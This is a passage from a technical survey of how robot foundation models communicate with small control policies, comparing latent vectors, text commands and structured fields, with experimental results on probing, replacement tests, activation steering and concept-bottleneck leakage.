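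Random sampling covers a high-dimensional vector space poorly. Suppose BFM-Zero did something dangerous for every command within 60 degrees of one particular vector. The cosine between that vector and a random point on a sphere in 256 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256} = 1/16$. An angle of 60 degrees has a cosine of 0.5, which is eight standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one random vector in $10^{15}$ comes that close, so a computer testing a million vectors a second would typically need more than 30 years to find one.

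A more practical method is to start from vectors the system uses and disturb them. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, did this with a controller that converts target poses to vectors on a sphere. They rotated each vector in a random direction by a set angle and measured how often the simulated robot still followed the motion. One test set contained 10,000 motions from a source also used in training, and the other contained 1,649 from elsewhere.

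| Rotation | Success, familiar source | Success, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 94.0% |

The angles must be in degrees, because rotations of 10 or 20 radians would go round the sphere more than once and scramble the vectors. A rotation of 20 degrees lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point on the familiar source. On the new sources, failures rose from about 27 motions to about 99. The robot's average position error rose by 28 per cent on the familiar source and 62 per cent on the new ones, so the success rate alone understates the effect of the rotation.

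Based on this test, this controller should perform about as well as before if a replacement foundation model's vectors stay within 10 degrees of the old model's. But the test used random rotations, and a real model's errors may not be random.

### Searching for behaviour nobody has tested

Swaminathan and colleagues show that a deliberate search can find much that random tests miss. They froze BFM-Zero, whose training included no objects to manipulate, and searched for sequences of permitted vectors that would make a simulated G1 perform three new tasks. The robot had to climb over a hurdle, lift a shutter and pass beneath it, and open a door while holding a cube.

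Their method, Latent Jacobian Steer, first proposes a change $\Delta u$ to the robot's joint targets, such as moving a hand upwards. It then calculates a small change to the vector that would make the policy produce roughly that movement:

$$\Delta z = J^\top \big(JJ^\top + \lambda^2 I\big)^{-1} \Delta u$$

The Jacobian $J$ is a 29-by-256 table that gives the response of each joint target to each number in the vector. The constant $\lambda$ prevents huge changes in directions to which the policy barely responds. The method rescales the new vector to the sphere, so the vector always stays in the permitted set. A simulator tries 1,024 candidates at each decision, and the search continues from the best one.

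The researchers compared this with a direct search, which used the same optimiser but changed the 256 numbers themselves. The table shows completed tasks out of ten runs. In the last two columns, the search could retry failed stages, and friction, mass and motor strength varied randomly.

| Task | Through joint targets | Direct search | Through joint targets, with retries | Direct search, with retries |
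|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Shutter | 7 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Door and cube | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

BFM-Zero can get through a shutter with vectors that stay within their bound, but someone who had run only the direct search without retries might have concluded that it can't.

The shape of the Jacobian helps explain the difference. There are only 29 joint targets, so to a first approximation at least 227 of the vector's 256 independent directions have no immediate effect on the robot. A small random change puts on average at most $29/256$ (about 11 per cent) of its squared length into directions that do have an immediate effect. For the same reason, Zeng and colleagues' random rotations probably understate the effect of a badly chosen rotation. A more severe test would use the Jacobian to find the rotation that changes the action most.

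These searches relied on full knowledge of the simulated scene and the ability to rewind it, and all three tasks were harmless. A foundation model is very unlikely to send such a sequence by accident. Training on reward, however, also searches for vectors that achieve a result, so it could make untested behaviour routine, as in the example of the robot that sweeps a glass aside. Tests also need realistic surroundings, because in an empty room the vectors that lift a shutter would only make the robot raise its arms.

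### Testing the large model alone

Engineers can test the foundation model by giving it recorded images and instructions. They can then pass each vector it returns, and the correct vector, through a frozen copy of the small policy and compare the actions, as in LCLA's action loss. This is better than measuring the distance between the two vectors, which can be misleading. In the CrossBFM results, the encoder's vectors for M3 and N1 were about equally far from the correct ones, yet M3 moved much more accurately.

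To know which vectors to test, engineers need a log of the vectors the foundation model sends during use and the sensor readings at the time. The vectors take little storage. SONIC's are 40 bytes each, so even 50 a second amount to 7.2 megabytes an hour. Engineers can use the log to check whether a coordinate has stuck at its limit, or whether the model sends vectors in a new kitchen that are far from any in training. They can also see which parts of the permitted set are used most, where extra tests of the small policy are most worthwhile.

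When engineers replace the small policy, they can replay the log to the new one and look for changes in behaviour before running it with the foundation model. A replay can't reproduce the whole system, though. If the new policy moves the arm slightly further left than the old one did, the camera will record a different image and the foundation model will send a different vector from those in the log. Small differences can grow over a long task, so a new pair still needs to be tested together, even if each part has passed every test alone.

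## What the vector reveals about the large model

Suppose the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the cup. The log contains every vector $z$ the foundation model sent, and an engineer wants to know whether the model failed to detect the glass or the small policy failed to use a vector that encoded it. To find out, the engineer has to separate what a program can decode from the vector, what the small policy uses, and what a person can understand, which can differ a lot. For example, the vector might vary slightly with the colour of the kitchen tiles, so a program could work out the colour from $z$ even if the policy never responds to it. The policy might also respond strongly to a pattern in $z$ that no engineer understands.

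| Method | Procedure | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Fit a simple formula or small network that predicts a known quantity, such as the cup's position, from the vector | The vector contains information about that quantity |
| Nearest-word decoding | Find the word whose embedding points most nearly in the vector's direction | The vector resembles a word that people can read |
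| Replacement test | Swap the vector for zeros, noise or a vector from another episode, then run the system | The policy's behaviour depends on what is in the vector |
| Intervention | Change one feature of the vector and run the system | The policy's behaviour depends on that feature |

None of these methods directly measures whether people understand the vector. An experimenter could test this by showing people some vectors and the robot movements they produced, then asking them to predict the movement for a new vector. If their predictions are no better than chance, the vector isn't interpretable to those people, even if a probe performs well on it.

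### Two frozen models playing Atari

*The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) used nearest-word decoding and replacement tests on the same system, which plays Atari games. Its slow model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, receives the positions of objects in the game and writes a few sentences of advice about once a second. Its fast model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, sees the screen and picks an action 15 times a second. The slow model has 8 billion parameters and the fast model has 9 billion, so the fast model is far bigger than the policies in most robots. Both are frozen, apart from a small output layer that the researchers had already trained to copy expert players.

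In the text version, the advice goes into the fast model's prompt. In the other version, an adapter with about 33 million weights converts the slow model's internal activations into eight tokens of 4,096 numbers each and places them before the fast model's input. The researchers trained an adapter for each game to make the fast model choose the same actions it would with the text. The table shows average scores over 12 attempts. Each version chose actions with the degree of randomness that had worked best on other attempts.

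| Game | Fast model alone | With text | With tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |
| Seaquest | 57 | 143 | 125 |
| Q*bert | 65 | 185 | 146 |
| Enduro | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Space Invaders | 135 | 162 | 142 |

The token version beat the text version by 57 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man and 28 per cent on Road Runner. Li and Shi count the other five games as ties because the differences could easily be due to chance, although the text version had the higher average in all five.

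The two wins are less secure than they look from the percentages. Scores on Ms. Pac-Man varied so much between attempts that the difference narrowly missed significance on one of the two statistical tests. In a separate run of Road Runner, the text version averaged 608, the same as the tokens' score in the table. Both wins also disappeared when the researchers made the fast model choose its actions with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one.

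An earlier version of the system used vectors of 256 numbers. On recorded data, it matched the text version's choices about as closely as the later version did, but it scored only 225 on Ms. Pac-Man, while the fast model got a score of 256 without help under the same settings. Four of its 12 attempts failed catastrophically. The vectors also entered the fast model differently, so this result doesn't show that 256 numbers are too few. They entered through added connections at two of the model's 36 layers, whereas the later tokens enter at the input, where all 36 layers can use them. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers could have kept the later design and compressed each token to 256 numbers along the way.

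Each message in the later channel contains $8 \times 4{,}096 = 32{,}768$ numbers, 512 times as many as SONIC's vector. Li and Shi don't describe the channel as bounded, but the adapter ends in a normalisation layer, which keeps each token's length at about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. In practice, the tokens therefore lie close to a sphere.

### What the tokens contained

Li and Shi looked for readable content in the tokens by comparing them with the embeddings of all 151,748 entries in the fast model's vocabulary. No token had a cosine similarity above 0.09 with any entry, and the closest entries were rare characters and code fragments. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would give a similar result, typically with a highest cosine similarity of about 0.07 across the vocabulary.

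A person therefore can't read the tokens as words, but the tokens may still have a definite effect on the fast model. Its layers can process many vectors that don't correspond to any word, including those it receives for images.

The researchers also compared the tokens with one another. Average cosines were between 0.80 and 0.89 for tokens from the same game and between 0.04 and 0.25 for tokens from different games. Within a game, the tokens changed little from one message to the next, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 between the messages' averages. Li and Shi conclude that the tokens mostly encode which game is being played, plus a little information about the current situation.

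That layer may be thicker than it sounds, because cosines of 0.92 and 0.97 correspond to angles of 23 and 14 degrees. But the fast model may use little of it. Each game had its own adapter, so the tokens would be alike within a game and different between games even if each adapter ignored the slow model and always sent the same eight tokens. Constant tokens could even raise the score, like a well-chosen fixed prompt. In Road Runner, for example, the fast model usually did nothing without help, so a constant push to run in the right direction might be enough for it to start scoring.

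### Replacing the tokens

To test whether the tokens' content affects play, Li and Shi replaced the trained tokens with zeros, then with random vectors of the same length, and ran each version 12 times per game. These were new runs, mostly with a fixed way of choosing actions, so some scores differ from those in the earlier table.

| Game | Trained tokens | Zeros | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
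| Ms. Pac-Man | 666 | 408 | 410 |
| Road Runner | 608 | 0 | 8 |
| Seaquest | 100 | 28 | 5 |
| Q*bert | 123 | 63 | 117 |
| Enduro | 7.8 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Space Invaders | 0 | 148 | 90 |
| River Raid | 360 | 1,013 | 1,003 |

The trained content clearly helped on Road Runner and Seaquest, and probably on Ms. Pac-Man. The fast model scored 256 on Ms. Pac-Man without any tokens, and adding eight empty positions raised that score by more than half. Comparing trained tokens only with no tokens would have wrongly included this gain in the effect of the content.

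On River Raid and Space Invaders, the trained tokens lowered the score. The fast model must have responded to them, since it scored much higher with zeros in their place. The text advice also hurt in these games, and the adapter had learned to imitate the text's effect. Across the seven games and a driving simulator, the gain from the tokens had a correlation of 0.93 with the gain from the text, as expected from the training objective.

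The driving test is the clearest case of a vector with no measurable benefit. On a route with several junctions, the system scored 85.1 with trained tokens, 89.5 with zeros and 97.1 with random vectors, over eight attempts each. Li and Shi consider the score unchanged and the tokens inert. The fast model scored 87.8 by itself and 85.1 with text, so there was no useful advice for the adapter to imitate. The adapter's actions matched the text version's almost perfectly, so measuring only how well it had learned would not have revealed the lack of benefit.

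Replacing the tokens with zeros or random vectors shows whether the trained content matters, but not whether the fast model needs a new message every second. To test that, the researchers could have used tokens from another moment in the same game, or the game's average tokens. If the score had stayed the same, they could have stored the eight tokens and switched the slow model off.

### Tokens from a chess engine

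*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did use tokens from other situations. In this system, the vector passes from the smaller network to the larger one. A frozen 240-million-parameter chess engine evaluates a position, and an adapter turns 1,024 of its internal activations into 32 tokens for a 14-billion-parameter language model. The language model also receives the engine's preferred moves as text. The researchers trained the adapter and language model on tasks such as predicting which move a human would play and which puzzles people would find interesting.

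The table compares the full system with versions trained on text alone, on tokens alone, and on both but with 8 of the 32 tokens taken from unrelated positions. For puzzles, it shows the rank correlation between predictions and people's results or votes. Another language model scores the commentary from 0 to 1.

| Task | Text only | Tokens only | Text and tokens | 8 tokens swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
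| Human moves predicted | 45% | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| Puzzle difficulty | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Puzzle interest | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Commentary | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The language model did almost as well without the text, so the tokens supplied nearly everything it used from the engine. Swapped tokens are a fairer replacement than zeros or noise because they resemble the receiver's normal input but contain the wrong information. Swapping lowered the scores only part of the way to those of the text-only version, perhaps because 24 tokens were still correct. But Harini S I and colleagues retrained the language model with the swaps in place, so it could learn to rely less on the tokens. The test therefore measures how useful correct tokens are for training. Swapping tokens only after training might have lowered the scores more.

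In the same study, a probe failed on activations that were useful to the language model. The probe, a network with about 0.7 million weights, was trained to predict puzzle interest directly from the engine's activations, and its predictions had a correlation of −0.07 with people's votes. The language model reached 0.52 with tokens made from those activations and only 0.08 with text. It has 20,000 times as many weights as the probe and has learned a great deal about how people play chess, so it can probably use patterns that mean little by themselves.

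Twelve strong players also rated the system's written commentary as more accurate and insightful than the text-only version's. This doesn't show that anyone could understand the 32 tokens, because the players were assessing sentences about chess positions. The language model had been trained to write commentary that scored well, and it could do that without reporting what the tokens contained.

### Information that the receiver can't use

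The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a probe succeeds but the receiver does worse with the vectors than without them. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a chain of four language-model agents that plan, criticise, refine and then answer. In the method they examined, LatentMAS, the first three agents pass on internal vectors instead of written text, and the agents are not trained to use them. A fixed matrix converts each vector to a form meant to resemble an ordinary word embedding.

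The researchers compared this method with an otherwise identical chain that keeps the earlier agents' prompts but passes no vectors. The table shows average percentage accuracy on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming for two sizes of Qwen3.

| What the agents pass on | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Prompts and vectors | 72.9 | 64.2 |
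| Prompts and vectors, without the matrix | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| Prompts and zeros | 78.9 | 82.6 |

Adding the vectors lowered accuracy by about 6 points in the smaller model and 17 in the larger one. Putting zeros in the same positions did not cause a similar drop, so the content of the vectors must have caused it. Comparing LatentMAS only with a single agent could hide this problem. On a test of school mathematics, the smaller model scored 90.1 per cent with LatentMAS and 87.8 per cent as a single agent, but the chain without vectors scored 90.7 per cent.

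Yang and colleagues also trained probes to identify whether a question was about physics, chemistry or biology. In the larger model, a probe on the planning agent's first vector scored 89 out of 100 before the matrix and 91 after it, compared with 22 for a probe that received only zeros. The matrix left the subject just as easy to decode. Yet removing it raised the system's accuracy from 64.2 to 81.5 per cent, so the vectors evidently contained information in a form the receiving agent couldn't process properly.

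Probes did worse on finer topics within each subject. For the same agent, the probe scored 47 with the first vector and 23 with all 20. Yang and colleagues interpret this drop as information fading as the vectors accumulate, but the 20 vectors include the first, so they can't contain less information than it does. The probe had 20 times as many inputs, and the later ones may have acted mainly as noise.

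These agents were not trained to use one another's vectors, so the losses are weak evidence of how well a trained interface would work. The mismatch between probes and performance still matters for robots. In LCLA, the frozen policy usually steered correctly even though a probe could recover almost nothing about the goal's position from the vectors it received. A probe's score can therefore overstate or understate how useful a vector is to the policy that receives it.

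### Changing features inside robot models

To show that a robot uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the robot. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines decoding and control separately. A feature is observable at a layer if one formula recovers it from the layer's activations for every input. It is controllable if one rule for changing the activations brings the robot's behaviour into a chosen range for every input. Real models satisfy these definitions only approximately.

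Their probes estimate a feature from a layer's average activation $x$ with the linear formula $\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$. In four VLAs, including π0 and its successor π0.5, the probes recovered information about the robot's state and its actions, and the state was generally easier to recover. To keep a feature below a limit $\xi_{\max}$, the researchers add the smallest change that brings the estimate down to it:

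$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

Suppose $x$ has just two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the probe estimates the height of the robot's hand in metres as $0.3x_1 + 0.4x_2$. The estimate is 0.5. For a limit of 0.4, the formula gives

$$u = (0.4 - 0.5)\,\frac{(0.3,\ 0.4)}{0.25} = (-0.12,\ -0.16)$$

and the new activations, 0.48 and 0.64, give an estimate of exactly 0.4. This guarantees only what the probe will output. The hand will stay lower only if the rest of the network also responds to that change.

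At least some decodable features are causal, since changing them in π0.5 often changed the robot's behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues report that their method made the robot respect the chosen limits better while still performing its tasks, in simulation and on a real robot arm, with about 1 per cent more computation. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of five VLAs, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) note that the same method changed how the robot grasped and which object it chose. They also describe earlier work in which changing individual units altered a robot's speed and how high it lifted things.

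Other information can be decoded from the activations but influences behaviour much less than this suggests. Grant and colleagues could decode the instruction from the activations of all five VLAs, but four of the models prioritised the image whenever the scene made the goal clear. One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded on 99.2 per cent of one set of object-moving tasks with the correct instruction and 96.0 per cent with an empty one. On another set, where the instruction was needed to identify the goal, emptying it reduced success from 98.8 to 12.0 per cent. A monitor could therefore decode the instruction correctly every time without showing whether the robot was following it.

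Grant and colleagues also recorded a model's activations during one task and used them to overwrite its activations during another. With π0.5, the robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, even though the camera showed a different scene. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1 per cent in SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent in GR00T N1.5.

On a real arm, the recorded activations made the robot switch tasks in 26 of 26 attempts in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. It never switched without them or when the researchers added a random change instead. The researchers then moved the target block 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. The robot closed its hand at the old position in all 50 attempts, whether or not another block was there. The activations seem to have encoded a place to reach for rather than the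 block itself.

In the simulated tests, activations were overwritten near the output of the network that generates the actions, where the movement may be largely settled. Their control over the robot is therefore less surprising than it would be at an interface further upstream. The result doesn't show whether a vector from a foundation model would also encode a place.

An accurate summary of the activations can still leave out information the robot needs to complete its task. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few active features that people can ideally name. For π0.5, one version averaged the activations over the 50 planned actions and captured more than 95 per cent of the variation in these averages. When the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. According to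 their analysis, the averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

### Why a short vector can be hard to read

The vectors in these studies contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. A vector with only two would be much quicker to test, but it wouldn't necessarily be easier to understand. Suppose a small policy needs the cup's position from left to right, $p$, and its height, $h$, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Training might produce this vector:

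$$z_1 = \frac{p+h}{2} \qquad\qquad z_2 = \frac{p-h}{2}$$

Both numbers stay between −1 and 1, and the policy can recover $p$ by adding them and $h$ by subtracting them. A probe would recover both quantities perfectly. But an engineer who raises $z_1$ alone will see the hand move both sideways and upwards, because $z_1$ mixes $p$ and $h$. Joint training doesn't favour separate coordinates, since the policy can undo the mixture.

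An engineer who discovers this particular mixture can also undo it. Undoing a mixture becomes impossible if the vector has to carry more quantities than it has numbers. Suppose the policy also needs the grip force, $f$, and training produces $z_1 = (p+f)/2$ and $z_2 = h$. A value of 0.5 for $z_1$ could mean a cup at the far right and a medium grip ($p=1$, $f=0$), or a cup in the middle and the strongest grip ($p=0$, $f=1$). A policy with its own camera can determine the cup's position from the images and calculate the force. An engineer who has only the vector can't, so a log without the camera images and sensor readings would be ambiguous even to someone who knew the formula. A shorter vector can therefore be harder to read, because each number is more likely to combine several quantities.

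Engineers often plot long vectors in two dimensions, placing similar vectors close together. BFM-Zero's vectors form clusters in such a plot, with similar movements near one another. The clusters show which vectors are alike, but not which differences between them affect the robot. In Li and Shi's study, the River Raid tokens resembled one another more than any other game's tokens did, so they would probably form the tightest cluster in a plot. But the fast model did nearly three times better without them.

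A plot can hide the important differences between vectors, because many plotting methods favour the directions in which the vectors vary most. If the colour of the kitchen tiles moves one coordinate between −1 and 1 while the grip force moves another by only 0.05, the vectors will separate by colour in the plot, even if colour has no effect on the policy's actions and a change of 0.05 in the grip coordinate is enough to break the cup.

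## Vectors compared with text and structured messages

A foundation model can also send the small policy something people can read. Suppose somebody tells the robot to put the cup down gently, away from the edge. The model could pass on this request as a sentence, as named fields with units, or as a vector of 16 numbers:

- Sentence: "put the cup down gently, away from the edge"
- Fields: action = place; object = cup; downward speed = at most 0.05 m/s; distance from edge = at least 0.15 m
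- Vector: 0.41, −0.87, 0.06 and 13 more numbers between −1 and 1

The sentence takes 344 bits (43 characters at eight bits each) and the bounded vector can hold 496, so size isn't the main difference between them.

| | Sentence | Fields | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Anything people have words for, often vaguely | Only what the designer made a field for, but precisely | Whatever the two networks learned to exchange |
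| What a supervisor can check | Whether the request makes sense | Whether each value is sensible, by eye or with a program | Whether the numbers are in range and resemble earlier ones |
| What a verifier can prove | Little, unless the system uses a fixed list of sentences | Rules that refer to the values in the fields | Rules that hold for every permitted vector |

The difference in what a verifier can prove is easy to miss. FEARL's proofs cover every $z$, so they could show that a robot never lowers its hand faster than 0.3 m/s. They couldn't show that it moves gently when somebody asks it to, because nobody can write down which vectors mean "gently". With fields, the rule is simple to state. Let $v$ be the speed limit in the message and $h$ the hand's height above the table, up to 0.5 metres, and suppose the policy lowers the cup at a speed of

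$$u = 0.9v + 0.02h$$

The speed exceeds the limit by $u - v = 0.02h - 0.1v$, which is largest when the hand is high and the limit is low. At $h = 0.5$, the speed stays within any limit of 0.1 m/s or more, but with the example's limit of 0.05 m/s it is 0.055 m/s, which breaks the rule.

### The case against plain language

*From LLMs to Actions* (2024) makes an early case for vectors. It argues that many movements, such as dancing to a song, are hard to describe in words. It also warns that fine-tuning a language model on robot commands can erase some of its ability to plan and reason. Its system, Latent Codes as Bridges (LCB), takes a vector from an added marker in the large model, as OpenHelix later did, and sends it to a pretrained policy. The paper states no bound on this vector, and its CLIP loss doesn't limit the vector's length either, because it compares only the directions of two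 vectors.

On the CALVIN benchmark, the researchers connected LLaVA to a policy that normally receives CLIP's embedding of the instruction, and tested the policy with and without LLaVA on instructions that GPT-4 had reworded.

| Instructions completed in a row | Policy alone | With LCB |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| At least 2 | 39.1% | 50.2% |
| At least 3 | 20.3% | 28.5% |
| At least 4 | 11.7% | 16.0% |
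| All 5 | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Average number | 1.42 | 1.78 |

The policy receives a vector in both versions, so this comparison doesn't really test vectors against text. LCB adds a 7-billion-parameter model, which could by itself explain why the system handles unfamiliar wording better.

Language Table, a simulated table on which an arm pushes coloured blocks, allows a fairer comparison. On its original tasks, LCB averaged 80 per cent success and the policy alone 77 per cent. The researchers then set harder tasks, such as finding the block nearest a corner and pushing it to another of the same colour, and compared LCB with a LLaVA model fine-tuned to write the exact commands that the policy knew. LCB did better at sorting blocks over many steps. At finding the right block, the text version did as well as a policy given the correct command, and LCB matched or slightly exceeded the text version.

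A person could describe any of these tasks in a sentence or two, so the experiments don't test the argument about dancing. They suggest that a vector can work at least as well as text where text already works. Li and Shi's Atari tokens, which were trained to imitate text advice, clearly outscored that advice in only two of seven games.

### Giving the policy more commands

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, kept text as the interface and trained the policy to accept more kinds of it. They started with about 38,000 task descriptions of robot recordings. Other models divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and wrote nearly 2 million commands for them, in six styles. For the cup, these might be:

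| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the cup on the table |
| Subtask | Lower the cup |
| Atomic motion | Move down and open the gripper |
| Gripper trace | Move along the pixels (120, 80), (135, 110), (140, 150) |
| Point | Release the cup at pixel (140, 150) |
| Combination | Move left from pixel (120, 80) to the tray at (90, 85) |

When a person chose the commands, a real robot arm succeeded in nearly every attempt. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they couldn't control the arm's movements directly. Limiting the person to one style of command lowered the success rate, but each new style still did better than task descriptions. Points and traces worked best with objects the policy couldn't recognise by name, and atomic motions worked best in tasks about spatial relations.

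A foundation model, Gemini 3.0, also did better with all the styles than with subtasks alone. In one attempt, the policy kept reaching for a vegetable instead of a hammer. Gemini then sent the arm right and up towards the hammer's handle. With subtasks alone, it could only have repeated "reach for the hammer".

These results weaken the case against text. Pixel coordinates can express positions that words describe badly, and a supervisor can still check them by drawing them on the camera image. But none of the six styles specifies a speed or a force, so the meaning of "gently" would still depend on the policy's default behavior. Chen and colleagues compared text with richer text, so their results don't show how a learned vector would have performed.

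### Commands that people can correct

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues) makes the strongest practical case for readable messages. It fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to turn requests such as "clean up only the trash" into short commands such as "pick up plastic bowl". A separate policy, π0, carries out each command. The vision-language model issues a new command every second, or immediately if somebody speaks. When a user said "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down.

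The Hi Robot experiments covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. On average, Hi Robot's accuracy was more than 40 per cent higher than GPT-4o's when both sent commands to the same policy. When a human expert sent the commands instead, the policy carried them out almost flawlessly, so most failures came from choosing the wrong command.

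Shi and colleagues also trained a single policy on the same data without the intermediate commands. It trailed Hi Robot by 34 per cent on command accuracy and 19 per cent on task progress. Its accuracy score is less reliable because the single policy produces no commands, so the evaluator had to guess the intended action from its movements.

Readable commands also make some failures obvious. GPT-4o once told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle", a mistake anyone can spot, whereas the corresponding vector might look like any other. Catching errors live is harder because each command covers a movement of one to three seconds, and a four-word command takes a second to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. A supervisor has time to stop the robot from putting the wrong filling in a sandwich, but probably not to stop its hand when it is about to hit a glass.

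### Do policies obey the words?

A supervisor who reads "put the cup down gently" learns what the large model requested, but the policy determines whether the robot does it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates instructions about what to do, such as "put the cup down", from instructions about how to do it, such as "gently, away from the edge".

The researchers collected failed attempts by five VLAs on a simulated robot arm. For each failure, another model received a video and wrote a correction, such as a different direction of approach. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then reran each attempt in three ways, with only a new random seed, with the correction, and with a correction that gave the opposite advice. The table shows how often each kind of rerun succeeded.

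| Model | Failed attempts | New seed only | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

Runs with a correction kept the seed that had already failed, which gave runs with a new seed an advantage. The comparison between good and reversed advice doesn't have this problem. Good advice rescued about 70 of the 684 attempts and reversed advice about 56, and no single model showed a clear difference. Reversing the correction is a replacement test for text, and these policies made little use of the text's content.

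Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which one instruction usually covers a whole recording while the robot's movements change. They retrained the models with a sentence describing each segment of the movement. In about 84 per cent of attempts, the arm then moved in the direction the correction specified. The rate for the original models was 53 per cent, and chance would give 50.

Even so, the retrained models didn't consistently succeed more often, and they failed a new test in which success depended on the added instruction. In one task, the instruction specified which way the arm should go around a transparent barrier that wasn't visible in the image. In every successful grasp, the arm passed over the barrier. In two other tasks, which specified where to grip a carrot or where to put a spoon, the models did no better than chance. These results come from one simulated arm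 and short tasks, but "away from the edge" resembles the instructions the models didn't follow.

The policies in Hi Robot and Steerable Policies follow their commands much better, probably because they trained on the same kinds of commands. So a designer can't assume that a policy that accepts text will follow every sensible instruction.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a different pattern in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Swapping "left" and "right" in an instruction, or deleting the instruction, strongly changed the predicted actions. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect. Direction words in these instructions often identify the object, as in "the left plate", which may be why the models respond to them and not to advice about technique. The result for absent objects matters for supervision because,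 if the large model's instruction names a hammer and there isn't one, the robot may pick up something else while the log still shows the instruction for a hammer.

### Task labels

Named fields avoid free-form wording. In *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks*, Ali, Saglain and colleagues (2025) restricted a language model to four labels: right of, left of, above and below. A small network receives the label and the positions of two markers on a screen, and moves one marker towards the requested side of the other. The network learned from computed examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and a tanh layer limits the size of each step. One version encodes the four labels as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This encoding is a one-number interface vector that is bounded, low-dimensional, discrete and interpretable.

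The labels have fixed meanings, so the researchers could switch between three language models without retraining the controller. A verifier could also check a rule for each label separately, such as never moving left when the label is "right of".

Compared with a language model that chose coordinates directly, the combined system raised success by 10 to 48 percentage points, depending on the task. The test is very easy, though. Both markers start at random on a square 800 pixels wide, and the task counts as done when one is at least 50 pixels to the correct side of the other. The chance that it is done before anything moves is

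$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{50}{800}\right)^2 \approx 0.44$$

This explains how one version could finish in an average of 0.85 steps. With only 20 attempts per condition, the results are modest evidence even for this task. Four labels also can't express "gently".

### Coordinates with names, and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck is a compromise between the fields of a structured message and a learned vector. Training pushes each coordinate to match a human-labelled concept, such as "the cup is fragile", and the next network takes only those coordinates as input. Researchers developed concept bottlenecks for image classification. A soft bottleneck passes on each coordinate as a probability between 0 and 1, while a hard bottleneck rounds it to yes or no.

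Soft coordinates can carry information unrelated to their names, which researchers call leakage. Suppose every cup the robot handles is fragile, and the table's edge is equally often on its left and on its right. The network outputs 0.9 for "fragile" when the edge is on the left and 0.8 when it is on the right. The policy moves the cup right for 0.9 and left for 0.8. A supervisor would read both values as "fragile" and not know that the number also determines which way the cup moves.

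*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the soft coordinate $\hat c$ adds about the outcome $y$ once the hard concept $c$ is known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Knowing only that the cup is fragile leaves two equally likely directions, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The exact score leaves no uncertainty, so the leakage is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. If the score matched the edge's side only nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and the leakage would be 0.53 bits. Bounding the score doesn't prevent leakage. A 32-bit floating-point number has about 8 million possible values between 0.5 and 1, so one coordinate that always reads as "fragile" could carry up to 23 bits of other information.

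*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated leakage in trained networks. In one experiment, the named concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. If all ten digits are equally common, perfect yes-or-no answers settle the matter for two of them and leave a coin toss for the other eight, for an accuracy of

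$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$$

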